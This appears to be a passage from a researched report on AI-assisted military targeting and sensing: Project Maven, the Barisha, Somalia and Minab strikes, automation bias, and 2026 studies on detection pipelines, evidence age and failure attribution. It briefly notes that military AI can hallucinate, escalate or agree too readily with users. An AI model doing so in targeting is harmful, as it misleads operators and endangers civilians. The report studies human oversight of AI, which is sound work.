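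Experiments on students may instead overstate the harm, because a student may accept bad advice that a trained operator would reject at once. The two errors may not cancel out. St John's study of Navy users and the study of nuclear crews are valuable because their participants were experts, but neither followed a crew through months of reliable service that ended in one failure, which is closer to what the Patriot and airliner crews faced.

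### Confidence, raw data and AI aids

Reasonable evidence supports displays that show how likely an alert is to be true. A likelihood alarm replaces the single alert with grades, for example one signal for a possible event and another for a probable one. Experiments have found that people using three-stage alarms distinguish true alerts from false ones better than people using an ordinary alarm with a low threshold. They also respond differently to different grades. Adding more grades may not help, because people may reduce them to "ignore" and "act". The grades can also be wrong when the data behind them are bad, as when Petrov received a false warning with the highest reliability rating.

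Access to raw data helps only if people use it. St John's users could see the dimmed aircraft and checked some of them, while Warden's participants often followed the most compelling cue without looking at the images. The difference may be due to how much effort a check takes, how strongly the display points to one answer, or the users' experience, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

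Another weakness of using the software's explanation to check its label is that, if the same model produces both from the same image, an error in the image can affect both. The explanation may still help an expert who knows what to look for, particularly if it points to a detail the expert can verify quickly. A fluent explanation that nobody has time to verify may simply make the label more persuasive.

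Much of this evidence predates current AI and does not apply equally to every system called AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another, and that researchers should specify which system they mean. They treat processing intelligence and recommending targets as separate uses with separate problems. They also cite Lushenko's 2026 analysis of how AI affects strategic decisions in the US military, a different job from watching a screen of contacts.

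Their distinction helps match the experiments to newer systems. Software that outlines possible vehicles in a drone image works like the arrow in Yeh's terrain, so a designer should test whether analysts still notice important objects it has not outlined. If the software also recommends which vehicle to attack, Rovira's results are also relevant, and the test should include wrong recommendations made after the analysts have learned to trust the software.

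## Maven and AI-assisted targeting

Maven, the US military's main software for planning strikes, marks objects in images and suggests which ones to attack. It began in 2017 as a project to label drone video, and by 2026 every major American command was using it to combine data from well over a hundred sources. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. A military database still listed the school as an Iranian military site. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Officials and journalists still disagree about how much Maven contributed to the strike.

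### From drone video to a map of targets

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics, according to *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Much of the public record comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the programme in 2026. She says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Maven's backers worried about China's military technology and hoped AI would speed up American operations, make strikes more accurate and protect civilians.

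Maven's early contractors included Google and the start-up Clarifai. Google left in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the Maven Smart System, which operators now use. Microsoft, Amazon and others make the AI that recognises objects.

Objects in drone video are hard to recognise because one may cover as few as three pixels. Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the early software could not. At one point Microsoft made the task easier by reducing its labels to two, "people" and "vehicles", although the military had wanted software that could distinguish men, women and children. A detector could pass a test on the simpler labels without helping an operator recognise civilians.

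Manson stresses that these early failures do not represent the current software. She says it began to improve in 2022, when the United States used it to help Ukraine find Russian forces. In one case the Americans identified what they believed was a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. But the current-affairs outlet GZERO Media reports that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another. An accuracy figure from before 2025, or from different terrain, is therefore weak evidence of how well Maven worked in Iran.

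### Barisha and Somalia

In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. They had focused most of their surveillance on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the conflict-monitoring group Airwars, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. The strike killed two of them, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only with Manson's book.

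The detection layer correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, but detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside. If Maven had missed it, the commander would probably not have ordered the strike. A higher detection rate can therefore increase harm to civilians if later steps can't tell them from fighters.

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm rose after the software arrived and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. The Intercept published a version of the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The number of strikes aided by Maven's algorithms remains classified, so the study relies on timing and cannot compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not.

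Timing is weak evidence here because American policy in Somalia changed in the same year. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era rules on strikes. Maven arrived nine months later. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first four, an increase from six a year to about 55. Total civilian deaths could rise sharply at that pace even if each strike became safer.

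Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* relays older Airwars figures in which the trend in civilian deaths depends on the measure. Airwars counted 134 to 174 alleged civilian deaths from 276 strikes and ground operations in Trump's first term, and 59 to 157 from 67 such actions under his two predecessors. The total probably rose, but deaths per action fell from between 0.9 and 2.3 to about 0.5 or 0.6. These figures can't show Maven's effect either, because they are grouped by president and Trump took office almost a year before the software arrived.

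The narrower finding that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is therefore much better supported than any claim that it increased harm. A proper test would compare similar strikes under the same rules, with and without the software, but only the military has the records for that.

### What the operator sees

Manson describes the Maven Smart System as "Google Earth for war", a map on which white dots mark objects. Each dot carries information such as the object's coordinates and elevation, what it is, and whether it is friendly. At least four kinds of automated layer sit behind the map.

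Object detection marks possible people, vehicles and equipment in images and video. Fusion then combines these detections with radar, satellite, text and other data. Manson counts more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), while other reports give a figure of more than 150.

The next layer nominates and ranks targets. In the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Maven can suggest targets and help staff set priorities, taking into account details such as fuel and munitions. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise relevant documents.

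| Layer | What the operator gets | What the operator also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | A marked object | How often the software is wrong in this terrain |
| Fusion | A dot with a position and an identity | Which source supplied the identity, and when |
| Nomination and ranking | Suggested targets in order of priority | Which labels the ranking relied on |
| Language model | A short summary of documents | What the summary left out, and which files the model could not search |

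GZERO Media reports that operators have little visibility into why the software flags a target, so they apparently get little of what the last column lists. The military knows that its AI can hallucinate, show bias, escalate, or agree too readily with users, but Manson says it does not yet have sufficient fixes for any of these problems.

A summary, like a radar filter, can hide a miss. If it omits the one document that contradicts the rest, an operator who reads only the summary sees a consistent case for the target. The operator can open the original files only if they are in the system and there is time.

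### Five times as many targets

According to Manson, Maven had the capacity to process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models to it, and 5,000 a day afterwards. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and about 11,000 in the first month, roughly 350 a day. "Process" may mean anything from listing a site to preparing a full strike plan, so the figures do not show how long anyone spent checking each target.

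Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. By his figures, and assuming a 40-hour week, planning time per target fell from between 50 and 100 hours to less than two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his comparison may leave out reviews by other staff. But if he is even roughly right, the planner can't have examined the evidence for each target in much depth.

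Reviewers can fall behind quickly when targets arrive faster. In a hypothetical example, 60 reviewers each work eight hours a day, 1% of proposed targets are wrong, and every ten minutes of checking finds half of the remaining errors. An error then survives *t* minutes of review with probability 2^(−*t*/10).

| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Wrong targets proposed | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
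| 1,000 | 29 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 14 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 50 | 34 |

Five times as many targets produce about 25 times as many wrong approvals, even though the software is no less accurate. The military could avoid this by employing 300 reviewers instead of 60, but it would lose much of the labour savings.

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first, came to accept it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. This fits the automation bias measured in experiments, though it is only one man's experience. His clicks may have passed candidates to a later review rather than authorised strikes. They also don't prove that he was careless, because a careful reviewer would click "accept" nearly every time if 99% of the suggestions were right. Trainers could distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones by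 inserting known false targets during training and counting how many each reviewer rejected.

### The school in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. UN and Iranian officials say the strike on the school killed at least 168 people.

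The most detailed account of the targeting is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Satellite images of the site from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry.

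The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that The New York Times found targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But the playground was visible in commercial images by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The officials' images may have been older or less detailed than reported, or someone may have looked at the evidence and failed to recognise it.

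It is also unclear who knew that the data was old. According to a HuffPost Greece article (Σγούρδου, 2026, *CNN*), CNN reported in July 2026 that military personnel had ignored warnings about outdated entries in the database. If so, the problem went beyond one analyst's note in the wrong system, and displaying the age of each entry might not have prevented the strike.

### How much did Maven contribute?

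Many people suspected AI immediately after the strike. In March, Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed people instead. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was probably a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff select in advance. It would have come from a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise.

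Human reviewers would also have looked at the target in the last 24 to 48 hours. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly commonly requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

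The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September described a larger role for Maven. They said staff fed the site into the system with its old label, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some Central Command staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

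Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After Minab, the company built a function that re-examines intelligence and looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software could help prevent such mistakes. It also suggests that before the strike Maven lacked a check that some of its users thought it performed.

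The two accounts agree that people created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. The Bloomberg account is probably more reliable about what happened afterwards because its sources took part in the inquiry, though they were anonymous and may have wanted to deflect blame. Nothing in the Bloomberg account suggests that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own. Expecting software to make a check it was not designed to make is a human error, but without the software, the staff would have had to make the check themselves or knowingly skip it.

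The officials also blamed staff cuts and the demand for a very large opening attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and one might not have identified the school.

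The Pentagon had not published its findings by October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, although people familiar with it said it had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would press for the report's release.

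United Nations investigators reported in September that they had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, in a way that "went beyond negligence". That duty to verify applies whether a person or a program proposed the target.

### How an old label gets through new software

On either account, the wrong label could have passed through the later layers without any of them breaking down:

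1. Analysts correctly listed the compound as an IRGC site.
2. Iran separated the school from the base, but nobody corrected the entry.
3. Fusion placed the old label on the map beside current data.
4. Planners wanted to hit IRGC naval sites first, so the label made the site a high priority.
5. Reviewers saw a target that matched the plan, with nothing on file to contradict it.
6. The missiles hit the building at the listed location.

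Only the second step introduced an error. Tests of the ranking or the missile guidance would have found nothing wrong, because both would have worked correctly with the data they received. Speeding up these steps could not make the label more accurate, and it left less time for someone to check the label against the site.

Adding feeds does not necessarily help, because several may copy the same database and its errors, much as four American displays showed the same false attack in November 1979. A useful check needs a source independent of the database, such as a new photograph or a local business directory.

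Labels also become less reliable with age, even if they were all correct at first. If 1% of listed sites change their use each year, 10 labels in 1,000 will be wrong after one year and 68 after seven. The dots on the map will look the same unless the software shows when someone last checked each label.

A designer could add a gate that holds back any target until someone confirms its identity with a recent image. This seems reasonable for fixed sites, since a building will still be there tomorrow. The gate would be harder to justify for a mobile missile launcher, which may leave before a second image arrives. The next section covers measurements of the delay such rules cause.

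### Does approval amount to control?

The military argues that people already miss important information and that Maven's software can search far more of it. In the Barisha case, software detected something people had overlooked, and a search of public records might have saved the school in Minab. The military also says that commanders make the final decision. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

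*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a congressional human rights hearing on 16 September 2026 at which critics answered this argument. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The person who presses it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when AI shortens the process, it becomes hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

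Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, rather than concentrate on its degree of autonomy. A small change in the input to a statistical model can produce a very different output, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why. This is a serious problem for object detection and language-model summaries, but it matters less for the central error at Minab, where investigators could trace the wrong label to a database entry.

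Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. He argues that a person under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, is the least reliable safeguard against its mistakes. He says designers and commanders should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. In his view, operators should then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing each target.

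This argument is persuasive for a Patriot crew with ten seconds to act. It fits Minab less well, because the target was a fixed building and the reviewers apparently had at least a day. They could have found information that Maven did not have. Monitoring for unusual patterns would probably not have helped, since one wrong label among 1,000 targets does not create a pattern. Santoro's emphasis on design is still useful, because commanders could have required an outside check on every fixed target before planning began.

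If each internet search took two minutes, checking all 1,000 first-day targets would take about 33 hours of work, which 20 people could finish in less than two hours.

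## Three 2026 studies that measured what added layers cost

An extra check on every target takes time, and an extra filter may remove real objects. Three studies from 2026 quantified such drawbacks. One traced individual misses through a working video pipeline, another calculated how old evidence becomes when several sensors must agree, and the third tested in simulation whether smoothing a sensor's readings improves decisions.

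### Sending findings instead of video

The American company Numberz.ai built a system for aircraft whose radio link cannot carry video. Onboard software analyses the pictures and sends only short reports. In *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested the system on flights over a car park where people had staged events for it to find.

The pipeline has eight stages. Early ones steady the picture, search it for objects five times a second and link the detections into tracks. A model of what is normal in the scene then divides the ground into cells and counts how often tracked objects visit each one. It gives every object a place score:

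*place score = 1 − (visits to the object's cell ÷ visits to the busiest cell)^0.35*

The gate passes objects that score above 0.55, meaning those in cells with less than about a tenth of the busiest cell's visits. For each of these objects, the software compares the image with the operator's written description of what to look for and scores the match from 0 to 1.

A single good match does not trigger a report. The software keeps an evidence score for each object, and at every detector update it adds

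*3 × (weighted average − 0.5)*

The weighted average gives the match score three times the weight of a score for how unusual the object is. If the object fails the basic tests, the software subtracts 0.25 from the total instead of adding the average. The total also decays by 1.5% a second, so older evidence counts less. The aircraft sends a report when the total passes 3.807.

Because of the decay, a tiny difference in an object's weighted average can decide whether it triggers a report. At a steady 0.504, the object would trigger one after about three and a half minutes. At 0.503, the total would level off near 3.0, and the object would never trigger one.

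The software also reuses each match score until it makes another comparison. On one flight it made 12 comparisons but updated the evidence 1,443 times, so it counted each score about 120 times on average. This repetition made the evidence look stronger than it was, as when two Patriot batteries reported the same interference.

### Three misses at three stages

Venkat and Anjali traced the four events staged on that flight through every stage:

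| Staged event | Place score | Highest evidence score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver sedan | 0.618 | 5.807 | Reported |
| Dark car | 0.702 | 3.192 | Passed the gate, but evidence fell short |
| Black pickup | 0.129 | 0 | Stopped at the gate |
| Handover | None | None | Never became a track |

The pickup was parked for the whole flight. Each update counted as another visit to its cell, until the cell had about two-thirds as many visits as the busiest one. As a result, the system treated a vehicle in that spot as normal. Engineers have long known of this problem in software that separates moving objects from a background.

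Venkat and Anjali recalculated the results with a looser gate that also gave credit for unusual speed and unusually long stops, but no more events passed. The pickup still did not pass because it had no speed, and the software compared its long stop with an average that the pickup itself had raised.

The trace shows where each event stopped, but not whether fixing that stage would have been enough. Even with a better gate, the image comparison might have rejected the pickup. For the dark car, the trace doesn't distinguish a weak match from the effects of the weights, the decay and the repeated counting.

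### A correction that lost a detection

The developers later corrected how the tracker measured speed. The box the software draws around a parked vehicle jitters slightly, and the tracker had counted this jitter as movement, measuring the parked pickup at 6.21 pixels a second.

The model of normality was supposed to learn only from moving objects, but the jitter had caused it to learn from parked vehicles too. After the correction, the number of observations it accepted on the traced flight fell from 228 to 33. The model needed 120 observations before it could score anything, so it produced no scores, and the system no longer reported even the silver sedan.

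With the corrected tracker, the system reported one of seven staged events over four flights and raised no false alarms. It reported that event on a flight with enough real traffic to train the model. On two flights, the model never had enough observations to work.

Venkat and Anjali call this a case study and claim no detection rate. Even if the seven events had been a random sample, one success in seven would be consistent with a true rate from under 1% to 58%. The company funded the work and produced it alongside a proposal for US government research money. The people who staged the events also recorded what had happened, and the footage is not public. But Venkat and Anjali did report the loss of their best detection, which counts in favour of their account.

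### The best figure came from an empty scene

The largest data reduction in the study was a factor of 155,830, the size of the original video divided by the size of what the aircraft sent. It came from a control flight with no staged events, during which the aircraft sent 16 routine status signals, totaling 22,240 bits, and no reports.

The earlier report on the silver sedan took 23,520 bits. One report of that size on the control flight would have lowered the reduction factor to about 76,000. Missing an event therefore raises the reduction factor, and a system with a broken detector could match the record as long as it kept sending status signals.

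The traced flight achieved a 41,977-fold reduction before the correction. The control flight's video had about 1.5 times the bitrate before any filtering, which explains part of the difference between the two flights.

The gate also saved computing time. On the traced flight, the image comparison took only 2% of the total and the detector took 91%. Venkat and Anjali describe the comparison as the less computationally demanding of the two, but its share was small because it ran so rarely. Each comparison took about twice as long as a detector run, and making all 1,443 would have multiplied the total computing time by about three and a half. There was still room to loosen the gate, since ten times as many comparisons would have added only about a fifth to the total.

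### How old is corroborated evidence?

Requiring several sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes decisions rely on older data. In *Decision Age*, Monzon Baeza (2026) worked out how much older the data is.

If each sensor reports every *P* seconds and each report takes *d* seconds to arrive, a report is *d* seconds old on arrival and *d* + *P* seconds old when the next one replaces it. At a random moment, the latest report's age is equally likely to be anywhere between those limits.

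With *n* sensors, there are *n* such ages, scattered at random along a line *P* seconds long. On average, *n* random points cut a line into *n* + 1 equal pieces. The freshest report is therefore one piece along, the second freshest two pieces, and so on. If the rule requires *k* reports, the evidence is as old as the *k*th freshest:

*mean age = d + P × k ÷ (n + 1)*

The table applies this to five sensors with a 10-second period and a 1-second delay. The last two columns, which are not from the paper, assume that each sensor independently detects 90% of real targets and falsely reports 10% of harmless objects as targets.

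| Reports required | Mean age of evidence | Harmless objects that pass | Real targets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 seconds | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4.3 seconds | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 6.0 seconds | 0.9% | 99% |
| 4 | 7.7 seconds | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 | 9.3 seconds | 0.001% | 59% |

An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers about 0.2 nautical miles in 2.7 seconds and 0.8 in 9.3. In this example, requiring three reports removes nearly all the false alarms and adds few misses. Requiring five instead of three adds more than three seconds and loses two-fifths of the real targets.

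Monzon Baeza claims in the summary that adding sensors makes automatic decisions older. This is true when the rule requires every new sensor to agree. But if the rule always requires two reports, going from two sensors to five cuts the mean age of decisions from 7.7 seconds to 4.3.

The formula also applies to rules that require planners to wait for recent images before approving a target. A rule of this kind might have protected the school in Minab. Suppose two satellites each photograph a site once a day, and the images take an hour to arrive. The evidence will be nine hours old on average if either image is enough and 17 hours old if the rule requires both, a difference that matters mainly for mobile targets.

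### One lost camera

Real sensors report at different rates, so Monzon Baeza also simulated a port with six kinds of sensor, ranging from cameras that produced a detection about every 1.5 seconds to ships' position broadcasts every 10 seconds. The evidence was 0.75 seconds old on average if any one sensor was enough and 7.10 seconds old if all six had to agree.

He set the age limit for evidence at 6.49 seconds, the time a 30-knot boat takes to cover 100 metres. The evidence never exceeded that limit when up to four reports were required. It was too old 14% of the time when five were required, and 62% of the time when six were.

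When the rule required five reports, losing the port's daylight camera raised the share of evidence that was too old from 14% to 62%. The two cameras together had almost never determined the age of the evidence, because other sensors were slower. But without the daylight camera, the rule needed all five remaining sensors, including the slowest source, the position broadcasts. Losing the position broadcasts instead raised the share only to 31%.

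These results assume that the sensors' timing is independent. If the five sensors in the table all reported at the same instant, the mean age would be six seconds however many reports the rule required. Sensors that share a congested link can also fall behind together, a case the paper does not cover. The simulation closely matched the formulas, but it made the same assumption about timing, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show how a real port would perform. The study used no operational data.

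Monzon Baeza also points out that an operator can't tell a symbol based on two-second-old data from one based on four-minute-old data. He proposes showing the age of the evidence divided by the oldest acceptable age, so that any value above 1 means the evidence is too old.

### Smoothing that made decisions worse

A layer can also make data older by averaging or smoothing it. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) tested this in a simulation of building ventilation. Sensors measured carbon dioxide every 15 minutes, and a controller increased ventilation when the level reached 1,000 parts per million.

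One controller used the latest reading, and another used the median, or middle value, of the last three readings to suppress noise. The standard for comparison was an ideal controller with access to the true level.

The controller that used the latest reading disagreed with the ideal one on 2.59% of decisions. With smoothing, this rose to 6.31%. If the last three readings are 940, 980 and 1,020, the newest is high enough to trigger more ventilation, but the median is still 980, so the smoothed controller waits another 15 minutes. Smoothing also delays reducing the ventilation again. Smoothing still led to worse decisions when Saad Saoud increased the sensors' gradual drift to eight times its normal level.

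The extra disagreements had almost no effect on the building because the air changed slowly enough that brief mistakes mattered little. Comfort fell by about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Saad Saoud also tested 48 combinations of controller and sensor condition, and none exceeded the limits he had set in advance for a meaningful difference.

The test was somewhat unfair to smoothing because the simulated sensors had noise, drift and missing readings but no isolated spikes, which a median filter removes best. A median filter would have rejected a lone spike like those on Qantas 72. The model was also synthetic and not calibrated to any real building.

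For military systems, the study supports only the general advice to test a filter by the decisions that follow from it, because cleaner data can lead to later decisions. It cannot show how often this happens with radar or how much harm it does. A ventilation controller can correct a mistake 15 minutes later, but an air-defence crew may get only one chance to decide.

### Repairs that make the whole system worse

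The tracker correction that lost the silver sedan is an example of a problem that researchers described about a decade earlier. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied software that captioned photographs. One component listed words for what it detected in the photograph. A language model without access to the photograph turned the list into 500 possible captions, and a third component chose among them.

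The researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output by hand, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. This tests a repair before anyone builds it. Before any corrections, 57.8% of 1,000 captions were satisfactory. Correcting the list of objects raised this to 69.1%, but correcting the activities lowered it to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%, slightly less than correcting the objects alone.

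The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven captions and could be chance. One case shows more clearly how correcting an error can make a caption worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the computer was removed from the list, the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses such a low probability that it described a person instead.

Correcting all three components raised the share of satisfactory captions to 86.9%. Choosing better among the existing captions helped more than improving the detector, which the designers had expected to help most.

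*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe how such dependencies build up. A team has a model that is nearly right for a new task, so it trains a second model to correct the first one's output. Another team may then train a third to correct the second. Each addition is quick, but every later model depends on the errors of the earlier ones.

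Suppose a radar reads 50 metres too far and a later layer subtracts 50 metres. If someone repairs the radar without changing the later layer, every corrected reading will be 50 metres too short. Sculley and colleagues call the worst case an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse. They don't measure how common this is. The practical answer is to test a repair on the whole stack and keep the old version until the new one passes.

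### Finding the layer at fault

A wrong final output does not show which layer caused it. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) tested a two-stage system that finds a target on a dashboard, a screen of charts. The first stage crops the screen to one part, and the second looks for the target there. The first stage was wrong in 38 cases, and the final answer was wrong in 24 of those and right in the other 14.

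The first stage was right in 376 cases, but the final answer was wrong in 150 of them. Only 24 of the 174 failures, about one in seven, involved a first-stage error. Testing the stages only in isolation would have missed 15 failures, because each stage passed when tested separately. In these cases, the first stage's selection was accurate enough to count as correct but cut off part of the target, so the second stage never received that part.

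Researchers also disagree about which stage to blame for a failure. *NovaPlan* (2026), which is about a robot that handles objects, attributes a failure to the first stage whose output the next one cannot use. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) attributes it to the earliest mistake that no later stage repairs, and also records when a later stage spoils a correct answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the checker if the checker missed an earlier mistake it was responsible for catching. At Minab, the first two rules would place the blame on the outdated database entry. The third could place it on a later review, if that review was supposed to check the entry.

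Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, warn that blaming the first component seen to fail can mislead, because an earlier one may have passed on an error too subtle for its own checks to catch. Their method needs no record of the right answers. They add fog, snow or blur to images from a railway inspection system, see which components change their output, and count how often each component's output changes when the system fails. This finds components that are easily disturbed, but a component that gives the same wrong answer with and without the added fog would look reliable.

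### Can AI find the fault?

Several teams have asked language models to find the failing step in systems of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks and pass work to one another. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) presented a test set of such failures and found that models rarely identified the right step.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models. They found the failing step in 43% to 52% of short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. The long set appears to have held only 28 transcripts, so differences between the models on that set mean little.

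A guess close to the real failure can still save an investigator time, but *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that with a small model, many guesses on the long transcripts were more than 30 steps away.

Fuller logs help investigators diagnose failures. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures and compared logs of outputs alone with logs that also included each step's inputs and the system's settings. With the fuller logs, an AI investigator identified the right component in 66% of cases instead of 54%, and the right step in 30% instead of 17%. When it could also rerun the system, it identified the right step in 33%. Chen and colleagues also judged that at least 21% of the failures in the 2025 set could not be reliably diagnosed from its logs, which contained only outputs.

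None of these tests used radar or air-defence software. If the input and settings have been saved, fixed rules such as a speed gate should be easier to diagnose than conversations between language models, because rerunning the rules gives the same result every time.

### What different records can establish

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage each object reached | Where the object dropped out | Whether a repair there would be enough |
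| Reason for each rejection | Which rule removed it | Whether the rule was right to |
| Inputs and settings at every stage | Whether a rerun gives the same result | Faults that depend on hardware or timing |
| Regular status signals | That the link and the software are running | Whether the system can detect anything |
| Independent record of events | What the system missed | Why it missed it |

The last record is the hardest to get outside a test. *GG-Nav* (2026), a study of robot navigation, uses exact data on the scene from a simulator to tell whether a target never entered the camera's view or entered it and went unrecognised. Investigators of a real miss have to get this information elsewhere. The FAA, for example, used the gyrocopter's known route to find the aircraft in stored radar data.

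Venkat and Anjali had a written log of the staged events, but their trace recorded only tracks. The handover never became a track, so the trace cannot show whether the detector missed the event or the tracker failed to link the detections. A log of raw detections would have shown which happened.

Recording the reasons for rejections can reveal problems that a count would hide. On the control flight, the software rejected 2,003 image comparisons: 730 because the object had not changed, one because it had checked the object too recently, and 1,272 because the evidence score was already too low to justify another comparison. The last rule saves work, but it can also prevent the second look that would correct an early wrong answer. An investigator who sees many rejections for low scores knows to check the first answers.

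Saved settings matter because two runs that look identical may differ. A university laboratory measured the pipeline's power consumption by running it on the traced flight's footage with the same declared settings as the original run. The pipeline made 28 image comparisons and sent three reports, whereas the original run had made 12 comparisons and sent one report. The records were not detailed enough to explain the difference, and the developers have since expanded them.

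Status signals let an operator tell a quiet scene from a failed radio. But on the two flights where the model of normality never gathered enough data, the aircraft kept sending ordinary status signals while it was unable to report the events it was looking for. Each flight's log recorded the problem, but nothing sent over the link indicated it. Status signals on the control flight averaged 1,390 bits each, and one more bit would have been enough to show the operator that the model was not ready.
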